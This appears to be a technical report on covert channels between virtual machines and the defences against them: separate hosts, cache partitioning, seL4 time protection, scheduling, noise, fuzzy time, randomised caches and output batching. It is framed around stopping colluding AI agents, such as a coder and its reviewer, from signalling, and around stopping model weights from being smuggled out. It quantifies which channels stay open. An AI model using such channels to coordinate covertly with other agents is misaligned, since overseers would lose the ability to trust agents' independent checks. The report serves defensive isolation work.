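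Short messages are much easier to send. At 5,000 bit/s, a channel carries 432 million bits a day, which is 54,000 of the pages in the table or nearly 1.7 million encryption keys. It could also deliver a model's written answers at over 600 characters per second. The prover would find it harder to get a forbidden model into the data centre, and regular memory wipes, which the survey suggests as an additional defence, would force it to restart the transfer each time. Two agents trying to coordinate don't have this problem, because each already has its model and most of the knowledge it needs.

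*Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* calls a system "continuous-source" if a leak does harm only when the sender can sustain a high rate, and "fixed-source" if a small, fixed amount of information is enough. A data centre protecting the weights of large models is mostly continuous-source, while a pair of agents meant to check each other's work is fixed-source. The same machines can be both, so an operator may need a rate limit for the weights and a much smaller allowance, counted in bits, for what passes between the agents.

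The two situations also differ in what happens after detection. MIRI assumes a prover that wants to stay hidden and loses if the verifier catches it even once, which would seriously deter a government that has signed an agreement. Moving a model out takes so long that the verifier has years to notice, whereas a 10-bit message between agents may be over in a second. An operator that discovers the message the next day can shut the agents down and recheck their work, but by then the reviewer may already have approved the change. It is also unclear how much the prospect of shutdown would deter an agent.

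Finally, the survey's defences work at the edges of racks, groups of racks and buildings. They do not restrict communication inside the smallest perimeter, because smaller perimeters would be too expensive. Two VMs on one host are always inside the same perimeter, so surrounding every rack with steel and jammers would not slow a signal between the VMs. Any limit on that signal has to come from how the host divides its processor, caches and memory.

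## How far do separate hosts, scheduling and partitioning close the channels?

Separate hosts remove every channel that runs through a shared processor, cache or memory module. Defences that leave two agents on one host remove only some of these channels, and the most thorough ones leave the most hardware idle. Which defence is worth its cost depends largely on whether an operator wants to separate a few groups of agents or every agent from every other.

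### Separate hosts

Giving each agent its own machine is too expensive for most purposes. DeepSeek, for example, would need more than 2,000 times as many machines to give each sandbox its own. Varadarajan, Ristenpart and Swift (2014) call dedicated hardware for each VM "hard isolation" and describe it as a straightforward but inefficient solution to leaks between VMs.

Separating groups takes much less extra hardware. Suppose a developer runs thousands of coding agents and thousands of reviewers, and mainly wants to stop the coding agents from signalling to the reviewers. It can reserve some machines for coding and the rest for reviewing, but then a rush of work in one pool can't spill over into the other. If coding needs 100 machines at its busiest and reviewing needs 80, but together they never need more than 150, the developer has to run 180 machines instead of 150, or 20% more.

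The coding agents on one host can still signal to each other. The rule also has to cover all of an agent's sandboxes, because an agent with sandboxes in both pools shares hardware with both groups and could relay a message. A rule that only keeps each coding agent off its own reviewer's host is weaker, because a third agent might share one host with the coder and another with the reviewer, and could relay messages if it cooperated. Separate sandbox hosts also don't close channels through the accelerators, network and storage that the agents may still share.

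A developer that rents its machines has less choice. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs EC2, describes two options, Dedicated Instances and Dedicated Hosts. Both guarantee that no other customer's VMs run on the same machine, but the customer's own VMs may still share one, so both options have the same drawback as Double-Dip. A developer that doesn't trust its own agents could rent a VM of the largest size for each group of agents, which should leave no room on the host for another VM.

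### Separate cores and threads

If agents have to share a host, the operator can at least keep them off each other's cores. It can reserve cores for each VM while the VM runs. It can switch off SMT, so each core runs only one thread at a time. Or it can use core scheduling, which lets two threads run on a core at once only if they belong to the same VM or to VMs that trust each other.

Reserving cores for each VM separates the VMs the most. Each VM then has its own small caches, internal buffers and branch predictors (which guess what a program will do next from what ran recently). This would have blocked the 2011 cache channel between VMs that took turns on a core, the 2019 channel through a processor flaw, and the 10 Mbit/s channel of 2023. But with at least one core each, only 192 VMs would fit on a DeepSeek host that has run 800, so the operator would need more than four times as many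 machines.

*Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that switching off SMT reduces a processor's computing power by up to 30%. With SMT off, VMs can still take turns on a core, so each one starts with the caches and predictors in the state the previous one left them. Core scheduling also leaves this channel open, but it wastes less computing power when VMs have at least two busy threads. A VM with only one busy thread leaves the core's other hardware thread idle.

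Separate cores still share the last-level cache and the memory modules, which carried the fastest channels measured between VMs. Giving each VM its own core would leave those channels open and might even make them faster. Much of the slowdown in such channels on real machines came from the hypervisor pausing VMs and moving them between cores, which rarely happens to a VM with its own core.

Core separation is therefore a much better defence against data theft than against covert signalling between cooperating agents. AWS points out that most side-channel attacks on processors have relied on sharing a core through SMT, but two cooperating agents can choose to signal through another part of the hardware.

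### Dividing the cache and the memory

A last-level cache is organized like a grid. The memory address of a piece of data determines its row, and the data can take any place in that row. If the row is full, new data displaces data already there, so one VM can displace another's data. Partitioning prevents this by giving each VM its own part of the grid.

Intel's cache allocation technology divides the grid by columns, which engineers call ways. A cache with 16 ways can therefore have at most 16 partitions. Page colouring divides it by rows and needs no special hardware. The hypervisor already decides which blocks of physical memory, called pages, each VM gets. Since the address determines the row, it can choose pages so that two VMs never use the same rows. Pages that map to the same rows have the same "colour", and a cache of size S with w ways and pages of size P has

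S/(wP)

colours. On the Intel machine that the *Time Protection* team used, the limiting cache had 256 kilobytes and 8 ways. With the usual 4-kilobyte pages, this gives 256/(8 × 4), or 8 colours, and so at most eight partitions.

Either method could separate a handful of trust groups, but not 800 microVMs. Page colouring also ties a VM's share of the cache to its share of main memory, so a VM that needs a lot of memory but little cache gets a lot of both. Saileshwar, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2021) make this criticism in *Bespoke Cache Enclaves* and propose new hardware that would divide the cache by rows more flexibly.

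Two well-known systems use these methods for the narrower purpose of protecting a program's secrets from its neighbours. StealthMem (2012) uses page colouring to give a program a small area of memory whose place in the cache the system controls, and the program can keep its encryption keys there. CATalyst (2016) does much the same with Intel's feature. *Time Protection* argues that such protection depends on the program's cooperation, and that only a mandatory mechanism can confine a program. Two agents that want to signal would avoid the protected area and use the rest of the cache.

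Mandatory partitioning can slow programs only slightly when there are few partitions. *Time Protection* reports tests of a standard set of scientific programs with only part of the cache available. On an Intel machine, most slowed by less than 2% with half the cache, and none by more than 3.5% with three-quarters of it. On an Arm machine, most slowed by less than 1%, and the worst by 6.5% with half the cache. Some programs ran faster with partitioning. One on the Arm machine ran 2.4% faster with a private half of the cache than when it shared the whole with a neighbour that was constantly filling it. But each program in these tests had at least half the cache. With 16 groups on a host, each would get about a sixteenth, and the slowdown would probably be larger.

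Partitioning the cache does not close channels through the shared route to main memory or through other shared hardware, such as the random-number generator. Intel offers a feature that limits each core's memory bandwidth, but *Time Protection* judges it insufficient against covert channels because the limits are only approximate.

Microsoft researchers have built a prototype that divides more of the hardware. *Preventing side-channels in the cloud* describes it as a version of Microsoft's hypervisor for one AMD server processor made up of several small chips, or chiplets. According to the related paper, *Principled Microarchitectural Isolation on Cloud CPUs*, the prototype partitions the caches, the banks of main memory, and the directories that track which cache holds which data. It slowed cloud benchmarks by less than 2% when each group of VMs had its own chiplet and its own connection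 to memory, and by at most 4% when page colouring replaced the separate memory connections.

According to Microsoft, this removed every side channel the team had identified. Because the prototype gets rid of shared parts instead of protecting a particular secret, it should also stop deliberate signals through those parts. This is the best evidence that VMs can run side by side on a cloud processor while sharing little hardware and losing little speed. But each group needs at least one chiplet, so the design isn't a way to separate hundreds of agents. The researchers also had to reverse-engineer the processor's undocumented internal layout. Microsoft calls that approach incomplete and says it won't scale to all the processors in a cloud, so it is working with manufacturers on future ones.

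### Taking turns

Partitioning gives each group its own part of the hardware. Time partitioning lets groups take turns on the same hardware and clears it between turns, so that nothing one group leaves behind affects the next.

Ordinary systems don't clear that much. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), which tests processors for leaks across isolation boundaries, notes that Linux doesn't empty the caches when the kernel, the core of the operating system, returns control to a program. It clears only certain buffers, to prevent known attacks. The tests therefore assume that other programs may observe a program's pattern of memory use, and report a fault only if the processor leaks more than that, so a processor could pass and still have a usable cache channel.

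Time protection, which the *Time Protection* team built into the seL4 kernel, is much stricter. It partitions the large caches by colour, because clearing them at every switch would take too long. It clears the small caches, predictors and other state inside the core whenever one group's turn ends. The team found that even this left several less obvious routes:

- **Kernel code.** Both groups use the same kernel, and the requests one group makes leave traces in the cache. In a test where only the programs' own memory was partitioned, this carried 395 bit/s. Each group therefore gets its own copy of the kernel.
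- **Clearing time.** Emptying a cache takes longer when it holds more unsaved data, so the length of a switch depends on what the last group did. The kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next turn.
- **Interrupts.** A device or timer that one group set up might interrupt another group's turn. The kernel holds each group's interrupts back until that group runs again.

The next table gives the results on the Intel machine, in thousandths of a bit per use of the channel. The last column gives the highest value expected from measurement noise alone.

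| Shared part | Unprotected | With time protection | Noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-one data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Level-one instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Store of address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch predictor (jump targets) | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Level-two cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Kernel code | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Clearing time | 8.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

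Most of the channels became indistinguishable from noise, but the level-two cache still leaked about 50 bits per 1,000 uses. The team attributes this to the prefetcher, which loads data it expects a program to need soon. With the prefetcher off, the leak fell to 6.4 bits per 1,000 uses, compared with 4.1 for noise.

The team counts a channel as closed or negligible if it carries less than one thousandth of a bit per use. That threshold is sensible for most purposes, but less clearly so for short messages. Each use of the kernel channel took 2 milliseconds, so 0.6 thousandths of a bit per use is about 0.3 bit/s. If that estimate is accurate, a 10-bit message would take just over half a minute to send.

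Time protection slows programs only slightly when turns are long. Switching between groups on the Intel machine took about 30 microseconds, up from less than one, but each turn lasted 10 milliseconds. With half the cache and a fixed switching time, the two programs the team chose as extreme cases slowed by 0.1% and 5.5%. The smaller cache caused most of the 5.5% slowdown.

Better hardware makes the clearing more reliable. The Intel machine had no usable instruction for emptying only the small caches, so the kernel had to fill them with other data and rely on undocumented behaviour. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) added one instruction to OpenC910, a commercial processor core with a published design, and used it with the core's existing clearing functions. In tests of two small caches and a branch predictor, the remaining signal was below the noise. Programs slowed by 1.0%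 on average with a switch every 10 million processor cycles, and the chip's size did not change notably. The design clears only state inside the core, so Wistoff and colleagues still had to colour the level-two cache.

Neither project stops cores that run at the same time from competing for the connection to main memory. *Time Protection* says this competition is probably impossible to prevent on current hardware, so to confine a program strictly, it requires that only one group run on the whole machine at any moment. It drops this rule for public clouds, arguing that covert channels are impossible to prevent there because VMs can talk to the outside world anyway.

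The strict rule applies to agents in closed sandboxes because they can't talk to the outside world. All the cores on each of DeepSeek's 192-core machines would have to serve one group at a time. If the agents in that group kept 40 cores busy, the other 152 would stand idle until the next turn. An operator with more machines than groups does better to give each group its own machines, which separates the groups more fully and needs no clearing. Taking turns on a whole machine makes sense mainly when several groups have to share it.

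### Unused time and changing shares

Fixed turns prevent signalling only if the scheduler leaves unused time idle. Most schedulers give it to another program that is ready to run. Suppose two VMs take alternate turns of 10 milliseconds on one core. When one is idle, the other runs in its place and gets twice as much done. Its progress therefore depends on whether the first VM is busy, even if the system clears every cache perfectly. A sender that was either busy or idle for a whole turn could convey up to one bit every 20 milliseconds, or 50 bit/s.

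Cai and Phan (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Events in Multi-Mode Cyber-Physical Systems via Scheduling Side Channels*, show how much such a schedule can reveal. On a home-security system, their observing program used less than 0.5% of one core and recorded only when its own work started and finished and which core it ran on. From these records, they identified the cameras' operating mode, which indicates whether anybody is at home, with 94.7% accuracy on hardware not used in training. Home-security systems and robots, which they also tested, run more regular work than a cloud host does, so their schedules are probably easier to read. But no program in these systems was designed to send a signal.

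Programs could see their core numbers in these tests. Hiding the numbers helped only a little, lowering the score for detecting a change of mode from 0.93 to 0.88 (1 is perfect) in simulations with four cores. Cai and Phan conclude that the times and cores an untrusted program gets must not depend on what the protected programs are doing. Any time those programs leave unused must stay idle, and their share must cover the most they could ever need.

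If each of DeepSeek's sandboxes had a fixed window big enough for its request, about nine in ten would leave at least 95% of it idle. Giving each group of agents a fixed window wastes less, because agents can use time that others in their group leave idle. Sharing that time also lets them signal to each other, which may be acceptable within a group.

Adjusting the shares to demand would recover some of the idle capacity, but the adjustments carry information too. Cai and Phan point this out for time windows, and it also applies to cache partitions that change size. An agent whose share of the cache suddenly increases learns that another program needs less.

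This leak has a simple upper limit. If the system picks one of k sizes every T seconds, each choice can convey at most log₂ k bits, so the rate is at most

(log₂ k)/T.

With eight possible sizes, each adjustment can carry at most 3 bits, so the limit is 3 bit/s if the system adjusts once a second. If it adjusts once an hour, two agents could exchange at most 6 bits through these adjustments during a two-hour task, which is within an allowance of 10 bits. The adjustments have to happen at fixed times, because otherwise their timing would carry information too. Slow adjustment recovers less of the idle capacity, since an agent's bursts of work often last only seconds or minutes.

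For VMs that take turns on a core, Varadarajan and colleagues proposed a compromise with less overhead in 2014. Their "soft isolation" guarantees each VM a minimum running time before another can interrupt it, which limits how often one VM can examine the state another has left in the hardware. For example, the kernel channel in the seL4 tests carried 395 bit/s with turns of one millisecond. With turns of 10 milliseconds and the same amount of information per turn, it would carry about 40 bit/s. That would usefully limit bulk data transfer, but an encryption key would still get through in under seven seconds.

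### What cloud providers do

AWS reserves whole cores for most of its VMs for as long as they run. Two VMs therefore never use the same core at the same time, and they don't share level-one or level-two caches. AWS names one exception, the A1 instance type, whose level-two cache is also its last-level cache and serves several VMs. AWS also never merges the memory of different VMs.

AWS is less categorical about the last-level cache, saying that some VM sizes can share parts of it "non-simultaneously". A place in the cache can therefore hold one VM's data and later another's, which is enough for a cache channel. Customers can avoid this by choosing a VM large enough to fill every core that uses a given cache. On a typical Intel server with two processors, half the largest size is enough. The document deals only with side channels and doesn't discuss competition for memory bandwidth, so it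 does little to rule out signalling between two cooperating VMs on one EC2 host.

AWS's cheaper "burstable" VMs resemble agent sandboxes more closely, because AWS promises them more processor time in total than the machine has. Two of them may take turns on the same core, and AWS clears the core's state at each switch. Cai and Phan's argument implies that clearing isn't enough if one VM's progress still depends on how busy the other is.

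Microsoft says its Azure cloud protects the resources inside each core by using core scheduling, clearing leftover state, and giving virtual processors separate address spaces. It doesn't report the performance overhead. Only the research prototype partitions the last-level cache and memory, which Microsoft describes as preparation for attacks that may become practical later.

MicroVMs are the more important case for agents. AWS developed Firecracker, a program that runs microVMs, and has used it for its function service, Lambda, since 2018. Firecracker's design requirements include protecting functions on the same hardware from covert channels, among other risks, running thousands of functions on one machine, and letting the operator promise more processor time and memory than the machine has. A system can hardly meet all three in full, because each of the stronger defences above either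 limits the number of partitions or leaves capacity idle.

The host setup recommended in Firecracker's documentation includes switching off SMT, not merging identical memory, enabling several fixes for known processor flaws, and using memory that resists a type of attack that corrupts neighbouring data. In 2023, Weissman and colleagues tested whether these measures were enough on a server with an Intel processor. They ran existing demonstration programs that steal data from a neighbour through processor flaws, both inside and outside Firecracker's microVMs.

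AWS's recommendations did not stop every leak. One leak worked between microVMs but not between ordinary programs on the same machine, and it continued with SMT off. A Linux setting stopped it, but AWS's list left that setting out, though most versions of Linux turn it on by default. Some Spectre-type leaks continued even with the recommended fixes in place and SMT off. The team concluded that Firecracker itself adds almost no protection against such leaks and depends on the host's software and the processor's updates.

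AWS agreed with that conclusion and planned to revise its recommendations. It said its own services were not affected because they have additional protections. That may well be true, but other operators who run Firecracker have only the published recommendations to follow. The bigger gap for two cooperating agents is that the recommendations include nothing that partitions the last-level cache or memory bandwidth, so the fastest known channels between VMs would stay open even if every recommended fix worked.

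Separate fixes can also conflict, because one may depend on something that another changes. Ramkrishnan, McCamant and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Secured Integration of Microarchitectural Defenses*, found eight such conflicts in models of proposed processor defences. They demonstrated a covert channel on a simulated processor that combined some of these defences without adjustment, and a repaired version resisted it. These were research designs, not the fixes on Firecracker's list, but the result is a reason to test defences together.

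### What the formal proofs cover

Tests can find a channel but can't show that none exists, so some engineers try to prove its absence mathematically. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that seL4's proof against storage channels doesn't extend to timing channels because the proof's mathematical model doesn't represent time.

In 2023, Buckley and other seL4 researchers showed how to prove protection against timing channels without calculating how long anything takes. The proof tracks which memory addresses the kernel touches and shows that one group's activity never affects what another group finds there. The result is conditional, because somebody must first extend a kernel's existing security proof with this record of addresses. The researchers have also changed seL4 to fit the specification, and their measurements agree with its predictions.

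The full proof is unfinished. Sison (2026) writes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that it relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, in which the hardware guarantees that software can partition or clear all the state that affects timing. A proof about a kernel can't show that a processor meets this guarantee, so a separate proof about the processor's design is needed. Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues work on this in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, for processors with special support for isolated programs.

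AWS has gone further than other cloud providers in verifying its hypervisor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to VMs' memory and runs on every VM type based on AWS's Graviton5 processor. AWS has proved that no unauthorised party can read or change a VM's private data through this component, that it behaves as specified, and that it never fails with certain kinds of error. The proofs had about 260,000 lines in December 2025 (Mulligan 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*) and about 330,000 when Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) presented them at a conference. They cover the main operations for starting, running and stopping a VM, and AWS is extending them to other operations.

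None of these three accounts lists timing among the proved properties. The proofs concern what a VM can read and change, and they assume that the hardware works correctly. A processor can work correctly and still run one VM more slowly because another is busy. The proofs are strong evidence that an agent can't read another VM's memory through a mistake in this component, but they would still be valid if two agents were signalling through the last-level cache.

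## What do added noise and coarser clocks achieve?

An operator can also leave the hardware shared but make it harder to signal through. It can add random delays, run background work, scramble the layout of the cache, make clocks less precise, or release outputs only at fixed times. Noise usually slows a channel without closing it, and it doesn't always have less overhead than partitioning. Its main advantage is that some forms also work against undiscovered channels.

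### What noise does to capacity

The next table uses the capacity formula to show how much a given amount of noise reduces the capacity of a channel that sends 1,000 raw bits per second.

| Error rate | Capacity | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 919 bit/s | 0.3 seconds |
| 10% | 531 bit/s | 0.5 seconds |
| 30% | 119 bit/s | 2.2 seconds |
| 45% | 7 bit/s | 35 seconds |
| 49% | 0.3 bit/s | 15 minutes |
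| 50% | 0 | Never |

At 45%, the received bits are only slightly better than coin flips, and a key still gets through in about half a minute. Capacity reaches zero only at exactly 50%. Close to that point, it is approximately

C ≈ 2.9 s d²,

where s is the raw rate and d is the distance of the error rate from one half. Halving the distance cuts the capacity to a quarter but never to zero. To keep this channel within an allowance of 10 bits in two hours, noise would have to push the error rate to about 49.93%.

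Operators can't fully control the error rate, because the sender and receiver can lower it by spending longer on each bit.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but noise on a real host comes in bursts, which makes it a weaker defence than its average error rate suggests. Suppose noise makes every bit a coin flip half of the time and is absent the other half. The average error rate is then 25%, for which the formula gives 189 bit/s. But if the receiver can tell the noisy periods from the quiet ones, the quiet ones alone carry 500 bit/s.

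### Random delays and background activity

Random delays hide a small change in timing among larger ones. A receiver can recover the signal by averaging many measurements, but the error of the average shrinks only with the square root of their number. Ten times as much random variation therefore requires about a hundred times as many measurements, which makes the channel about a hundred times slower. Even so, a hundredfold cut to the 362 kbit/s measured on EC2 in 2017 would leave 3.6 kbit/s, and the delays would also slow legitimate programs.

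Where the system adds the delay matters as much as its size. *XenPump* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2012) adds a module to the Xen hypervisor that monitors the requests VMs make to the hypervisor and delays those that a timing channel might use. In tests, it lowered the capacity and accuracy of a channel based on shared memory. But a VM doesn't send the hypervisor a request each time it reads its own memory, so such a module can't delay the reads that the fastest cache and memory channels rely on.

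Background activity does affect the caches and the memory. In the earlier experiments on busy machines, it removed between 8% and 85% of a channel's capacity. But it also slows legitimate work, as DeepSeek's chess test showed, so an operator that runs extra work just to create noise could easily slow its agents more than it slows a channel between them. The extra work also has to vary unpredictably, because a steady load slows every measurement by about the same amount and hides little of the signal.

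A crowded host already produces some of this noise, but an operator can't rely on it because the host may be quiet at night or between jobs.

### Fuzzy time

A receiver in a timing channel has to compare its own progress with some clock. Hu (1992) describes "fuzzy time", a set of techniques that adds noise to every clock a program can use. Hu's employer, Digital Equipment Corporation, built it into the VAX security kernel, a hypervisor designed for the A1 rating under the US government's criteria for secure computers. The main worry was a memory bus shared by several processors, which could carry covert signals at more than 1,000 bit/s.

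In the defence described by Gray (1993) in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, the kernel holds back every event that could serve as a clock, such as timer signals and notices that a disk operation has finished. It delivers them together at random moments, on average 20 milliseconds apart, and rounds the time of day to the nearest tenth of a second. The receiver can then take about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. Each processor has its own random clock, so the sender doesn't know when one of the receiver's readings ends and the next begins.

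Two programs could try to make up for the lost readings by putting more information into each one. Hu argued that this helps only logarithmically. If each reading used to convey one bit, making up for a 20-fold drop would take 20 bits per reading, which requires 2²⁰, or about a million, distinguishable levels of activity.

How much information still gets through is less certain. Hu reported a remaining rate of under 10 bit/s for the bus. According to Gray, the developers got that figure by writing a sender and a receiver and measuring their speed. Such a test gives only a lower bound on the capacity, because better programs might communicate faster. Trostle (1993) analysed a mathematical model of a fuzzy-time system and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bit/s, which a redesigned scheduler and other measures could reduce or close. The model covers the whole operating system, not only the bus,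 so the two figures don't strictly conflict. Still, it would have been risky for an operator to treat 10 bit/s as an upper limit.

Gray tried to calculate the bus channel's true capacity and concluded that the problem was intractable. The simple formula doesn't apply, because the chance of a tick arriving at any moment depends on when the last one came, so one reading affects the next. A numerical solution is no easier, because it has to find the best mix of all the patterns a sender could use. A sender that can switch between two levels of activity every millisecond has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns in a tenth of a second, which is more than 10³⁰.

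The developers reported that fuzzy time took up 5–6% of processor capacity in tests with several programs running. Gray points out that this figure is a poor guide to response times. Each request to a disk or other device waits for a tick before it goes out, and the reply waits for another. Fuzzy time also rules out programs that need the exact time, and it uses more than 1,400 random bits per second. The developers accepted lower-quality random numbers to get that many, although anyone who can predict the ticks can undo much of the protection.

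*Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) applies the idea of coarser clocks to cloud computing. This is harder on modern processors, which give programs direct access to a counter that advances with the processor's clock. Even without that counter, any steady activity that a program can observe may serve as a clock.

How much a coarser clock hinders an agent depends on its task. An agent that edits documents could work just as well with a clock rounded to a tenth of a second. With the same clock, an agent that has to make a program faster would need test runs of about ten seconds to measure a difference of 1%. An operator could therefore give precise clocks only to the agents that need them, provided those aren't the agents it most wants to isolate from each other.

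### Randomised caches

In an ordinary cache, a program can use memory addresses to work out which of its data compete for the same row. A randomised cache uses a secret key to compute the row. Some designs also change the key regularly or choose at random which data to displace.

The strongest claim is for MIRAGE, a 2020 cache design unrelated to the 2026 paper of the same name on model serving. It displaces a random entry from anywhere in the cache. According to the analysis in *Mirage*, two pieces of data would conflict over a particular row less than once in 10,000 to 10¹⁷ years. *Randomized Last-Level Caches Are Still Vulnerable to Cache Side-Channel Attacks* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that two other designs, CEASER-S and ScatterCache, did not prevent the row conflicts they were meant to prevent, and proposed repairs. *SoK* (Bhatla, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2025) compared the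 features of such designs and found that no single feature gives comprehensive protection, though certain combinations are effective.

All of this concerns an observer who wants to know which data an unwitting program has used. Two cooperating programs need less detail, because one can signal to the other through the total amount of cache it uses. Chakraborty, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Evaluation of Randomized Cache Designs against Cache Occupancy*, found in simulation that this worked through an ordinary cache and through all four randomised caches they tested. With MIRAGE, the receiver needed only about a third as much cache activity as with an ordinary cache. MIRAGE protects against side channels by letting new data displace anything in the cache, but this made the covert channel easier because every program's cache use then slightly affects every other program.

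*Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE* (2025) disputes another result from the same work, the theft of an encryption key through MIRAGE. But it accepts that two colluding programs can signal through total cache use, and notes that MIRAGE never claimed to prevent this. In their reply, *Addendum* (2025), Chakraborty, Mishra and colleagues say that designing an efficient cache that resists both kinds of leak is an open problem.

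A covert channel can be reliable even when the cache places data at random. In *LeakyRand*, Verma, Mishra and Chaudhuri (2025) measured a channel through a cache that, like MIRAGE, can displace any entry at random. On average, no more than one bit in 10,000 was wrong. By the capacity formula, errors at that rate reduce a channel's speed by about 0.15%.

Randomised caches once seemed to add little overhead, but most of the evidence came from simulations, which leave out much of the physical design. A post on the research blog Computer Architecture Today contrasts them with partitioned caches, which isolate programs completely but can slow them significantly as the number of cores grows. Wang, Kosak and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Caches in Hardware*, built four randomised designs into a complete processor on a reprogrammable chip and ran a standard set of programs to completion. The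 next table shows their results beside those of the covert-channel simulations.

| Design | Slowdown as first built | Slowdown after redesign | Signalling through total cache use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterCache | 3.9% | Not redesigned | Possible, with about a third more activity than in an ordinary cache |
| CEASER-S | 18.9% | 9.0% | Same as ScatterCache |
| SassCache | 11.5% | 6.8% | Not tested, because Chakraborty's team thought it improbable |
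| MIRAGE | 34.9% | 13.4% | Possible, with about a third of the activity |

Most of the larger slowdowns happened because the extra circuitry forced the whole processor to run at a lower clock speed. A commercial chip might slow down by a different amount, since wiring causes much of the delay and a reprogrammable chip has its own wiring constraints. Even so, these slowdowns are larger than the under 2% that most programs experienced with half of a partitioned cache.

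SassCache is the one design expected to resist cooperating programs, because it partly partitions the cache, confining each group of programs to its own subset with little overlap between subsets. But in the simulations by Chakraborty's team, programs using SassCache failed to find their data in the cache 14% more often than with an ordinary cache, and 57% to 69% more often when the caches used other rules for choosing what to displace.

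### Fixed times and fixed sizes

A system can remove variation from what others see instead of adding noise. If it releases outputs only at fixed times and pads them all to the same size, an observer can't learn how long the work took or how much it produced.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system in which AI agents can't open network connections or files directly. They submit structured requests, which the system collects and sends out in fixed time windows, and a gateway pads the outputs to blocks of a fixed size. The system also limits the rate of requests and can require outputs to follow a template, because an agent could otherwise convey something by choosing between two acceptable wordings. The paper aims to reduce covert channels to a low rate that the operator can model and monitor, and doesn't expect to eliminate them. The design is conceptual,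 and the paper reports no measurements. It acknowledges that fixed windows may add latency.

If an observer can distinguish k outcomes in each window of T seconds, the timing and size of outputs together convey at most (log₂ k)/T bits per second. The same limit applies to adjusting cache shares at fixed intervals. If all outputs are the same size, an agent can only choose whether to send one in each window, so k is 2. Windows of 10 seconds then allow at most 0.1 bit/s, or 720 bits in a two-hour task. A request waits 5 seconds on average, so an agent that makes 200 requests one after another loses about 17 minutes. Limiting the leak to 10 bits in two hours would take windows of 12 minutes, which few agents could work with. Sending a dummy output whenever there is no real one removes the agent's remaining choice and reduces the limit to zero, but it adds traffic.

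Unlike an estimate based on noise, this limit holds however clever the sender is, but it covers only what passes through the gateway. Two agents on one host can each observe their own speed without sending a request, so batching doesn't affect a channel through the last-level cache. Batching suits channels where the agent times something it can reach only through the system. For example, a harness that returned the model's answers only at fixed times would hide whether the model server had reused cached results.

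Ford (2012), in *Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control*, proposed extending the idea to the inside of the sandbox. Programs would run deterministically, so their results would depend only on their inputs and not on how fast they ran. A program that can't observe its own speed can't receive a timing signal. Timing information could then leave only with the outputs, which queues would release at a set pace. Programs could still share the hardware flexibly, which strict partitioning prevents. The drawback is that agents couldn't measure how fast their code runs inside a deterministic sandbox, and ordinary multithreaded software normally depends on timing in many small ways.

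Random padding can also come with a mathematical guarantee if the sender's influence has a known limit. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which protected VMs send each other encrypted summaries of many people's data. In one example, a message was 190 or 217 bytes long depending on what a single person had contributed. The team now adds a random amount of padding, scaled to the largest difference one person can make. The guarantee, called differential privacy, is that changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any observation by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more padding. The relative overhead halved each time the number of groups in the summary doubled.

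The guarantee is weaker against a deliberate sender for two reasons. Each further message weakens it, because the values of ε add up. A program that controls the whole summary can also change its length by far more than one person could. The timing of messages between the VMs is a separate leak, which Bell-Clark and colleagues list as open research.

### Noise compared with partitioning

Gray proposed "probabilistic partitioning", which mixes noise with partitioning and so allows a direct comparison of the two. A shared bus switches at random between two modes. In the secure mode, each processor may use the bus only in its own fixed turns, so no covert signal gets through. In the ordinary mode, the processors compete freely for the bus. Gray assumed 100 clock ticks per second and 100 levels that the receiver can tell apart, which gives a capacity of 100 × log₂ 100, or about 664 bit/s, when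 the bus is always in ordinary mode. As the bus spends less time in ordinary mode, the capacity falls almost proportionally.

The speed available to a single busy processor falls in proportion too. With four processors, it can use the whole bus in ordinary mode but only a quarter in secure mode. If the bus spends half its time in each mode, the channel's capacity is about 332 bit/s and the busy processor gets at most 62.5% of the bus. Reducing the capacity to 10 bit/s requires secure mode about 98.5% of the time, which leaves the busy processor with 26%. Full partitioning would leave it with 25% and close the channel. So an operator that needs a very low channel capacity gains almost no speed by stopping short of full partitioning, at least on this bus. When all the processors are busy, neither mode wastes any of the bus's bandwidth.

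Partitioning also gives a stronger guarantee than noise. If two VMs share no part of a cache, they can't signal through it, however long they try or however cleverly they encode the message. With noise, the operator has to estimate what the best possible sender and receiver could achieve, and the history of fuzzy time shows that this is hard even for one bus.

Partitioning and noise also affect honest programs differently. Partitioning stops a program from using its neighbours' idle capacity but makes its speed more predictable. Noise leaves that capacity available but makes the program's speed, or at least its measurement of that speed, less predictable. Agents already get misleading timings on crowded hosts, and random delays would make this worse. An operator that wants both isolation and reproducible test results therefore has two reasons to prefer partitioning.

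Coarse clocks weaken every channel that depends on timing, including unknown ones, while partitioning protects only the shared parts that the operator knows about. Gray counted this broad coverage as a major advantage of fuzzy time, along with needing no special hardware. Noise also works for any number of VMs, so an operator that packs hundreds of microVMs onto a host and won't buy more machines may have no other defence that covers all of them.

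Added noise works best against a signal that is already weak. When the error rate is near 50%, capacity scales with the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so if partitioning cuts the signal to one-tenth of its strength and the noise stays the same, the channel becomes about 100 times slower. An operator with a few groups of agents could partition the cache between the groups and give coarse clocks to every agent that doesn't need to time its code.

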